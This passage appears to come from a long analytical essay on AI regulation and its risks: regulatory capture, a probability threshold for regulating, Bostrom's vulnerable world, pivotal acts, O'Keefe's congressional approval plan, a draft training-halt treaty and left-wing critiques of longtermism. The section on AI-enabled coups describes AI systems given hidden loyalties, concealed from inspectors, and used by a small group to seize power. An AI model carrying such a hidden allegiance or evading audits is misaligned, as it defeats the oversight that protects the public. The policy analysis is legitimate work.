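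These stories are fiction, but Amodei reports something similar from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. When the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, he says, the ones that barely matter can easily take 95% of the effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A company can usually revise its own policy faster than a legislature can revise a law. Amodei also accepts the point, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws until the risks were clearer, and waited until 2026 to ask for binding tests.

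An agency can also be underfunded even when its work has broad political support. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties support the controls, but Congress has not given the agency enough money to enforce them properly, and its computer systems are outdated. Ball grants that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited good people.

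*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends that governments build up their competence before they regulate much. It proposes powers to collect information, protection for whistleblowers, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. These measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies. The plan doesn't assume that governments are already competent, since it is meant to help them become so. But it depends on legislators paying to prepare for a danger that many of them doubt, and the export control agency isn't an encouraging precedent.

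The claim that power will stay in good hands has been tested most severely since 2024. President Trump replaced President Biden's executive order on AI safety with one that favoured deregulation. In 2025 the AI Safety Institute, where Christiano had taken his post, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose evaluations concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, concludes from these changes that nobody can assume a government's goals will match the goals of AI safety. But policy can also reverse again. Amodei welcomed a later Trump order as a small step towards a larger role for government.

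Mehta proposes a system modelled on bank regulation, in which AI companies would report dangerous findings to a government clearing house. He then explains how a government might abuse it. Officials could use the reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force companies to cooperate with intelligence services, demand secret access to their systems, or punish those that had fallen out of favour. Even a voluntary scheme carries this risk, because a hostile government could inherit it and make it compulsory without changing its structure. He suggests several protections:

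- The law would limit what officials may do with the reports and punish other uses.
- Companies would not have to hand over the models themselves or their users' data.
- A board that included companies and civil society groups would oversee the scheme.
- Companies could challenge important decisions in court.
- The scheme would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

Mehta says these measures would reduce the danger but not remove it. Some also have drawbacks for advocates. A law that lapses unless legislators renew it gives industry lobbyists a regular opportunity to end it. Mehta also tentatively suggests sending the reports to the same underfunded bureau that Ball uses as his example of neglect.

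### Comparing real governments with real markets

Even if governments are short-sighted, open to lobbying, often clumsy and liable to change their minds, regulation could still be better than nothing, because the alternative has faults too. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach to public policy, which compares a flawed real institution with an ideal one and therefore rejects the real one. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow's argument that free enterprise invests too little in research and that government or another non-profit body should therefore pay for it. Demsetz replied that Arrow had examined only the market's faults, and that finding out whether government would do better required examining government as well.

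Zhang (2025) argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that proposals for regulating AI make the three errors that Demsetz identified. The first is to assume that the grass is greener on the other side. Supporters of licences and audits describe how profit distorts companies' decisions, but often fail to explain why a government with less expertise and slower procedures would do better. The second is to expect a free lunch, as with a Chinese rule that listed so many kinds of forbidden output that, in Zhang's view, it would turn ChatGPT into "'Sorry'GPT". The third is to design policy for better people than those who exist, for example by requiring chatbots to avoid careless statements that people make all the time. Zhang says the essay criticises a way of thinking and doesn't refute any particular proposal.

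Defenders of markets can make the same mistakes. Zhang argues that competition pushes companies to keep making their systems safer, and that this works best when users can see the improvement. That may well be true of a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but it is much less likely to be true of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because ordinary users would never notice the ability and most of the victims wouldn't be customers. The R Street essay suggests that competing private bodies could certify AI systems, and that those with lax standards would lose credibility and business. It mentions credit-rating agencies as a model, but those agencies gave their top grades to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Reputation is also a weak safeguard because lax standards might not be discovered until something fails, and the first failure could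 be a catastrophe.

Kokotajlo did briefly make the comparison that Demsetz asked for. He said that supporters of regulation know it often misfires or stifles progress, but argue that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". The researcher Richard Ngo distrusted this form of argument in general. Drawing on the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, he said that people who think everything is doomed should try not to break anything, because the best hope is that they are wrong, and if they are, their drastic measures could do real harm. Kokotajlo answered that the same reasoning would rule out surgery on a patient who seems likely to die without it.

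Surgeons know roughly how often an operation kills the patient, and other doctors can check the diagnosis. Nobody has a comparable record for agencies that regulate superhuman AI, and experts still disagree about how dangerous such AI is. Some risky operations are still worth trying, but the fact that a patient is dying isn't enough to justify every operation.

### Whether advocates have thought about it

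Ngo also said in 2024 that advocates hadn't thought very much about how capture might make existential risk worse, and that he had seen little writing about it. A commenter called Orpheus16 replied that nearly all the AI policy people he spoke to regularly could name ways in which regulation might do more harm than good. Ngo didn't dispute that, but said he meant more serious thought than "cursory brainstorming", such as papers, talks or at least blog posts. Kokotajlo was surprised, because he remembered often raising capture with Ngo in private. He thought he had called it the most likely outcome, and said it had made him question whether their work was helping.

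Ngo's complaint is out of date where it concerns regulatory capture, because the literature that Ngo couldn't find now exists. Wei and colleagues published their study later in 2024, and the philosopher Thomas Metcalf published a paper on AI safety and regulatory capture in 2025. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses Stigler's theory alongside the benefits of regulation. Not all these writers are safety advocates.

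Less has been written about the danger that the state itself poses. Mehta wrote in July 2026 that proposals for governing AI "rarely confront" this possibility, though some people have begun to. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, points out that presidents depend on soldiers and civil servants who have values of their own, and that obedient AI systems could remove this check on presidential power. It suggests giving Congress a say over the government's most important uses of AI. Amodei writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

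A person can also be suspicious of regulators and still support a particular law, as the legal scholar Peter Salib does in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). He is sceptical of AI regulation in general but wants targeted rules against catastrophes, and he is puzzled that others who say the same keep opposing the actual bills.

Most of this work, however, lists ways that regulation might fail and suggests remedies. Ngo asked the harder question of whether failed regulation could leave the world in more danger than no attempt to regulate, and how likely that is.

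### How likely regulation has to be to work

Simple arithmetic shows why people who agree about government can disagree about regulation. Let p0 be the risk of an existential catastrophe without regulation, p1 the risk if regulation works, and p2 the risk if it misfires and makes matters worse. If regulation works with probability q, the overall risk with regulation is q × p1 + (1 − q) × p2. This is lower than p0 when:

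q > (p2 − p0) / (p2 − p1)

The top of the fraction is the harm that a misfire does. The bottom is the whole gap between failure and success. Here are four cases with invented numbers:

| Case | p0 | p1 | p2 | Regulation must work with a probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate danger, mild misfire | 10% | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| Severe danger, mild misfire | 50% | 20% | 52% | 6% |
| Moderate danger, bad misfire | 10% | 5% | 20% | 67% |
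| Severe danger, bad misfire | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

In both cases with a mild misfire, failure adds two percentage points to the risk. Success removes five points when the danger is moderate and thirty when it is severe. Someone who thinks the danger is severe could therefore expect the government to fail nine times out of ten and still reasonably want it to try. The LessWrong survey suggests that many people around AI safety have a low opinion of government. This reasoning may explain why they still support strong measures, since it doesn't require trust in officials.

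The critics have a stronger case if failed regulation would do serious harm. Ngo thought that the regulation favoured by people with very high estimates of the danger had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at aligning AI. On that view, even a severe danger from AI doesn't justify gambling on a poor regulator. He concluded that people who put the risk at 10% and people who put it above 80% were perhaps no longer natural allies.

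Regulation can backfire even when the government means well and is competent in the ordinary sense. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model with a regulator, a company that develops a general-purpose AI system, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak safety standards that bind only the specialists can make the final product less safe than no standards would. Appropriate standards for the company and the specialists can improve both safety and performance. One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that companies would lobby successfully to shift requirements from developers to the businesses that deploy their systems. The result is only from a model, but it suggests that such a shift could reduce safety.

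If regulation can at worst have no effect, p2 equals p0 and the threshold falls to zero. Considering only existential risk, any chance of success would then be enough to justify regulating. "Governments are useless" is therefore a much weaker objection than "governments would make things worse", although people often use the two interchangeably.

The formula counts only existential risk and leaves out other harms, such as slower medical progress, higher prices and lesser abuses of power. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, estimated one of these harms. About 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic, so he reasoned that the benefit of a one-year pause would have to exceed 0.7% for people who care mainly about those now alive. If that harm occurs whether or not the pause works, the thresholds with a mild misfire rise from 29% to 39% and from 6% to 8%.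 The estimate is high, since it assumes that AI would have saved everyone who died during the year of the pause. Kokotajlo thought that a year's pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett doubted that anything could improve the odds that much, because he put the total risk at not much more than 10%.

The formula also compares regulation only with no regulation, so a law might pass the test and still be worse than a narrower law, or than waiting a year to learn more. The formula allows only two outcomes, but a real law could reduce one danger and increase another. People's politics also affect the numbers they choose. Someone who distrusts the state will probably pick a low q and a high p2, and someone who distrusts companies will probably pick a high p0. Nobody has yet regulated superhuman AI, so neither can check their numbers against a track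 record.

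## Whether strong controls on AI could lead to tyranny

The worst unintended result of AI regulation would be tyranny. A government strong enough to stop anyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI system might also be too strong for anyone to remove. A tyranny that lasted forever would itself be an existential catastrophe, so people who worry about existential risk have reason to fear some of their own proposals. Many of them do, but they disagree about whether rules on AI make tyranny more or less likely.

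### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

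Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of a near miss, because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would have failed, because somebody would have leaked or rediscovered the secret. Governments would then have had to confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informants, police raids and constant monitoring. Many cities are destroyed even in this version, which is his optimistic one.

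The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

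- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom has little hope of preventing mass destruction by changing people's motives, since one remaining fanatic might be enough to cause it. That leaves two general remedies. Preventive policing would let states intercept almost anyone who began to prepare such an attack. Global governance would settle the gravest disputes between states, even when they had strong reasons to cheat.

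Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could watch everyone in the world for less than 1% of world output. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers how governments might use it.

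Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He concludes that it provides a "pro tanto reason" for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason in their favour that others might outweigh. He offers no overall judgement on whether to adopt them, and suggests that anyone who wanted to act might begin with modest steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

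Bostrom argues that a surveillance system would take years to build, but a new danger might leave only days to respond, so the system might have to exist before anyone knew that they needed it. He admits that "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use the system that way, and suggests designing it so that several independent parties must consent before it works. He also thinks that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis, and that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Even a single superpower that could impose its will on everyone else would satisfy his argument, so people who want global governance to be legitimate as well as effective need other reasons for legitimacy.

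In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" hardly discusses AI as a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A footnote describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose to somebody more reckless. Because the race involves only a few powerful actors, it calls for global governance. Bostrom thinks more domestic surveillance could make conflicts between states worse. The surveillance necklaces would become relevant to AI only if dangerous systems became so cheap that almost anyone could build one.

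### Singletons and pivotal acts

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could defeat any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI would all qualify. A singleton could end arms races because it would have no rivals. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that humanity or its descendants would eventually form one.

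The main danger, in his words, is that "all the eggs are in one basket." Today, rivals can overtake a badly governed country, its people can leave, and reformers can point to better places. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton, and better surveillance might let it last forever.

A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects, for example by ending the danger from unsafe AI. The definition doesn't require force. One suggestion was to use AI to create digital copies of human researchers, who would quickly work out how to make AI safe. But some people thought that the first team to build a safe artificial general intelligence should use it to destroy everyone else's AI hardware.

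The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against this idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agreed that such AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe system. But he didn't think the first team therefore had to stop them by force, because long before then it would probably have developed abilities striking enough to persuade influential outsiders, who could help regulate the technology. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated a forcible shutdown, but he didn't think they were a majority of effective altruists and rationalists, and he said the leading laboratories didn't share their view.

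Critch also thought that a company would do harm merely by planning to attack its rivals' property, because frightened rivals would hurry and take more risks. He wanted humanity to have some way of disabling dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want an AI company to be in charge of it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed instead that many people and institutions change course together, which would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

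One commenter replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favoured pivotal acts usually did so because they doubted that the United Nations or anyone else would listen. Another commenter suspected that the libertarian background of some of the field's founders had made them too pessimistic about regulation. If that is right, the alarming idea of a pivotal act owes more to distrust of government than to faith in it, because people who expect states to do nothing may conclude that somebody else has to take control.

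### How bad tyranny would be, and how long it would last

Some people would rather risk extinction than tyranny. In the discussion under *AI regulation is unsafe*, the commenter Rudi C wrote that human extinction was preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state, and that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Another commenter replied that people who push for extinction have no experience of death either.

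Much of this disagreement is about values, but the comparison between tyranny and extinction also depends on how long the tyranny would last. If a tyranny ends after a century, the survivors' descendants can still build something better, which extinction would make impossible. A temporary tyranny could be as bad as extinction only if it were so terrible that its victims would have been better off dead.

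Past tyrannies have often fallen for reasons that AI might remove. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that rulers can't antagonise their police and soldiers too much, since the police and soldiers can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Automated police and soldiers would weaken this restraint, and AI could also help a government predict protests and shut them down before they had any effect.

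A commenter called RussellThor described a related belief, that the Soviet Union collapsed with the technology of the 1970s but would have survived with the computers of 2020. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in rationalist discussions, called this pure speculation, since China still relies on markets and nobody seems to be trying to plan a whole economy with modern computers. RussellThor admitted never having seen a detailed argument for the belief. But Wei Dai's reply only addresses economics. A government could leave prices to the market and still use computers to control its people, and RussellThor had cited Xinjiang as an example of something Stalin would have liked to do but couldn't.

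Another worry is that emergency powers outlast emergencies. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might obey the law for many years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and would tempt anyone who later wanted to abuse it.

History gives this worry some support. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure and kept them until 1952. A new government abolished them after a motorist refused to show his card and a senior judge criticised the police for routinely demanding them. The power outlasted the war by almost seven years, but it ended because people could refuse, go to court and vote. Controls on AI would be harder to end if AI had already weakened those protections. The danger from AI might also last for as long as anyone knew how to build it, without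 the obvious end that a war has.

### Ngo's two charges

Richard Ngo warned that strict regulation could cause an existential catastrophe through totalitarianism. Daniel Kokotajlo challenged him to say which regulations he meant, among those that people with a P(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, above 80% were seriously advocating. Ngo didn't name any in that discussion, though Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt was an obvious candidate.

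Kokotajlo also denied that anyone in AI safety was pushing for totalitarianism. He may well be right, but Ngo was worried about what the controls could lead to, whatever their supporters wanted. Ngo had a related fear that governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Another commenter made a better reply to that, arguing that anyone who wants to keep governments out of AI needs a rule excluding them.

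Ngo also criticized the movement itself. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, which he wrote in 2024 while working at OpenAI, he described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, favors people who worry about AI when awarding jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research and models secret.

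Ngo accepts that nobody achieves much without seeking some power. He thinks the AI safety movement seeks it more than most advocacy groups do because its members judge actions by their results, feel that time is short and concentrate on elites. Outsiders can't check the members' motives, so they look at who gains power and often resist. His examples of this resistance are the criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of an accelerationist movement in favour of openly released AI.

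He recommends informing the public, creating ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He later added that nobody should think it is their job to "ensure" that things go well. People who do, he argued, will be tempted to control everyone who might spoil their plan, and when that provokes resistance, they will want more control.

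The charge is plausible, but Ngo has no measurements showing that AI safety advocates seek power more than, say, trade unions or environmental groups do. Advocates can also influence a law without controlling the powers it creates. Those who persuade Congress to set up a licensing agency will not necessarily run it, although some of their colleagues might.

Orpheus16 had argued in the earlier discussion that AI safety's culture leaned away from government. He or she said that social pressure had discouraged people from policy work for years, while private companies made nearly all the decisions, and that a large role for government would have seemed natural if the field had attracted national security officials instead of "Bay Area libertarians". Ngo's charge could also be true, since a movement can be wary of the state and still eagerly collect money, recruits and influence in companies.

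A later reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but thought his advice had little value. The reviewer argued that AI safety will become more polarised in the United States as it becomes more prominent, and that only deep electoral reform could prevent this. That may be a good reason to doubt that a more cooperative strategy would avoid a backlash, but it doesn't make concentrated power any safer.

### Tyranny without regulation

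Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, thinks advanced AI makes totalitarianism more likely, and supports a pause partly to gain time to prevent it. Kokotajlo also supports some regulation because he expects it to reduce that danger.

The research organisation Forethought has developed this view furthest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize a country:

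- **Singular loyalty:** leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- **Secret loyalty:** somebody gives AI systems a hidden allegiance that others find hard to detect.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people in a company or government have sole use of AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattacks.

Exclusive access to AI makes the other two risks, systems loyal to a leader and systems with secret loyalties, more dangerous. Forethought suggests that a head of state could ask AI how to introduce loyal systems into the army, while a chief executive could use it to hide secret loyalties from inspectors.

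A company might not need to plan a coup to take power. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies could develop, for their own use, intelligence and cyberwarfare abilities that match a state's but have no democratic checks. Governments might then come to depend on these companies for vital operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that small advantages could also grow. If growth keeps accelerating, whoever starts slightly ahead gets proportionally further ahead, even if everyone follows the same growth path.

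Tom Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Nobody has a track record to check this estimate against, but the concern isn't fringe among safety advocates. *Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, places it among the world's most pressing problems, though it ranks an AI takeover first.

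Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* treats power grabs as about as important as misalignment and much more neglected. Even an AI that does exactly what its user wants would be catastrophic if the user were staging a coup. The paper includes presidents and generals among the possible culprits, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that safety advocates simply trust government.

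However, tyranny may be more likely to develop gradually than through a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that democracies now more often decline because elected leaders expand their own powers over time. A safeguard designed to detect a sudden seizure of power could miss this.

To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to limit their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Similarly, rulers have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander can take over. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that dividing control would work for AI only if no coalition could disable every means of recovery. Two suppliers that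 depended on the same data centre, for example, would offer little protection.

Sharing power in this way can conflict with other safety measures. People who fear theft or misuse will want very few people to have access to the strongest models, but such exclusive access could make a coup possible. Leicht's *Locked Down* accepts that AI creates security risks, but warns that careless controls could leave the most advanced systems to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Leicht would divide authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies.

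### Checks on the government's own AI

The most detailed proposal for restraining the government's own AI is Cullen O'Keefe's plan for "advice and consent", published by LawAI in May 2026. The US Senate already confirms the heads of departments. If a few AI systems come to do most of a department's work, O'Keefe reasons, their design will matter at least as much as who is in charge. His plan has five steps:

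1. Congress lists sensitive uses, such as criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and military deployment at home.
2. A law bans AI from those uses by default, with exceptions for testing and for narrow systems that pose little danger.
3. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal for a particular system, including its safeguards, test results, permitted users and permitted purposes.
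4. Congress negotiates changes and approves the system, if at all, by passing an ordinary law.
5. Officials who wilfully break the ban, and suppliers who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe imagines a system that combines security camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications to find possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. It might uncover thousands of real crimes, but it might scrutinise only the president's opponents, who would struggle to prove in court that the government had singled them out.

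For this reason, O'Keefe doesn't think "law-following AI", which would refuse illegal orders, would be enough. Laws have gaps, and a clever system could find them. A LawAI workshop in 2025 also considered the risks of "perfect enforcement", since a government that could punish every breach of the law would be oppressive in a different way.

The obvious objection to O'Keefe's plan is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. He would give Congress a new research office, with separate staff for each party. Gridlock would not threaten liberty under his plan, because the ban would stay in place until Congress acted. But the delay could keep useful systems from the police and the army, which would create pressure for wide exemptions.

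Two other weaknesses seem more serious. A Congress loyal to the president might approve almost anything. Federal prosecutors also work for the executive branch, so a president who ignored the ban would be in charge of the people who enforce it. The penalties for suppliers might therefore matter most, because a company has to consider what the next administration's prosecutors will do.

### A public reporting rule

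Whether a control on AI makes tyranny more likely depends on what power it creates, whether anyone can stop the abuse of that power, and what would happen without the control. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal does well on all three. It would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project to build artificial general intelligence. Companies would also have to publish the goals and limits they intend their AI to have, and explain why they think it has them.

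The premise that safety requires dangerous new powers does not hold for this rule. Officials could demand documents and punish companies that lied, but journalists and opposition parties would learn everything that officials learned. That is an advantage over Mehta's clearing house, which would give officials private information. A government could still enforce the rule mainly against companies it disliked, but the companies could go to court, and the public could compare their reports. The premise that people would be freer without the rule also looks weak, because secrecy inside companies could help make a coup possible.

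Supporters of the rule can also overstate its benefits. Companies might lie, and a truthful report helps only if somebody acts on it. Hostile states could use detailed reports to identify which models are worth stealing. The most serious gap is that a rule for companies would not cover classified government projects, so it could expose a chief executive who was planning to seize power but not a general using such a project to do the same.

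### A worldwide halt on training

A worldwide halt is a much harder case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some well-known models of 2025 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, leading AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The halt could last for decades.

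At first, inspectors enforcing a halt would watch data centres. Almost nobody owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so the claim that a halt requires surveillance of everyone, as in the High-tech Panopticon, is false at this stage.

It could become true later. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI to about a third each year. If t is the number of years until one chip can do what now takes 16, then:

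3^t = 16, so t ≈ 2.5

To delay that point for twenty years, governments would have to slow the improvement from a factor of 3 each year to about 1.15, because 1.15²⁰ is roughly 16. The limit may include a large safety margin, which would give governments more time. But if progress continued at the old rate, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and AI would start to resemble Bostrom's easily made nuclear bomb. Scher and colleagues say that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor home computers and that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable.

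They would therefore also restrict research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They describe these restrictions as controversial and normally a bad idea. The halt would put a small profession under surveillance instead of the general public, and the restrictions might spread to other kinds of AI research if those began to look dangerous.

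Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the current path carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which perhaps one to ten people would control. This argument works only if those people can make the AI obey them. But they say in the same draft that developers are not on track to achieve this, in which case the likely result is extinction rather than dictatorship. The argument is therefore strongest for readers who are more optimistic about alignment than Scher and colleagues are.

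A halt also wouldn't remove existing AI, which governments could keep using for surveillance and policing. It might prevent a dictatorship based on superintelligence but leave a more ordinary one possible. A halt would need to come with something like O'Keefe's limits on government use of AI.

The fear of a singleton is only partly justified. An Executive Council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty, and each country would check the other's compliance itself. The council would control AI but not taxation or territory. The two rivals would have good reason to expose each other's cheating, but much less reason to object to an exemption that suited them both. Rudi C feared such a "selective pause", in which powerful states carry on and everyone else stops. Kokotajlo replied that most supporters of a pause want it to cover the leading laboratories, but the council wouldn't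 have to follow their wishes.

The draft also does not guarantee that the halt would end. It suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment research has a long record of success and experts agree that the methods work. These conditions are sensible, but someone has to decide when they are met, and by then the governments on the council might have grown used to their powers.

Waiting would make a halt more intrusive. Once developers have trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, authorities must control how people use AI as well as how companies train it, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. Someone who fears tyranny but thinks governments will eventually impose a halt should therefore prefer an early one.

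## The criticism from the left: rule by unelected experts

The fear of tyranny is mostly about who might control AI one day. Many critics on the left are more concerned about who makes the decisions now. They say that "AI safety" sounds neutral but carries an elitist and often market-friendly politics. They make three separate arguments, and a person can accept one without the others:

- A small, unrepresentative group decides what counts as the danger.
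- Concern for the far future draws attention and money away from the harm AI already does.
- Faith in technical experts takes the place of democratic decisions.

### Who defines the danger

Some of the earliest criticism came from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, reviewed the best-known writing on existential risk while working at two research centres that specialised in it, one in Oxford and one in Cambridge. They argued that most of this writing shares a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs:

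- **Transhumanism:** people should explore becoming posthuman beings with much longer and richer lives.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, whoever enjoys it.
- **Strong longtermism:** the best choice is often the one with the best expected effect on the very distant future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's early definition covers any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the wider group that includes utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp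 accept that an unpopular view may be true, but think it reckless to rely on a single view when so much is at stake.

Critics also call the field elitist, meaning that its members are unrepresentative of the population yet have a say in decisions. The surveys show that AI safety advocates are clearly unrepresentative. But so are central bankers and climate scientists, so the label matters only if the advocates' unusual views lead to worse policy.

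Cremer and Kemp think that the future existential risk scholars hope for influences their proposals. Their example is *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years. Ord recommends research on making advanced AI safe, instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp observe that scholars of existential risk are often more willing to halt dangerous biological research than AI development. They suspect this is because AI is central to the future these scholars want, while risky virus experiments are not.

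Cremer later described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish the paper and whether funders would punish their institutions.

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors describe effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk as one "epistemic community", meaning that they share both values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper analyses four mechanisms that hold this community together and spread its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. It describes a hypothetical undergraduate who joins a reading group on the ethics of AI, finds the forums, chooses a career because of them, and ends up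 building language models at a technology company. The student picks up moral convictions and factual beliefs from the same people.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed and several other critics for a podcast. Ahmed said that some computer science professors had taken money from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation to get out of teaching for a semester, without asking what the foundation wanted to achieve. She had also seen forum posts that advised people to play down a project's links with effective altruism. She wants researchers to disclose such ties, as they would money from a tobacco company.

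That seems a reasonable request, but the study can't show that the community is wrong about AI or that it is unusually closed. Climate scientists also recruit students, publish forecasts and award prizes. Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to examine the AI ethics community in the same depth, so they have nothing to compare AI safety with. The critics have also had to rely on one another. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue that contained the study, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers, after she found that much work of this kind struggled to get published.

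Still, a community that depends on its own forums and funders may miss its own mistakes. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by working outside it, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

### Longtermism and present harms

Longtermism is the view that people should give the far future much more weight in their decisions than they do now. Strong longtermism adds that, in at least some situations, people should choose what is best for the far future, even if another choice would do more for people alive today.

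The usual argument for it multiplies the number of lives at stake by the change in the probability of losing them. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could yet live if humanity never leaves Earth. About 8 billion people are alive now, so the expected benefits of reducing the risk of extinction would be:

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved among people alive today | Expected lives saved or made possible, including future people |
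|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 10 million |

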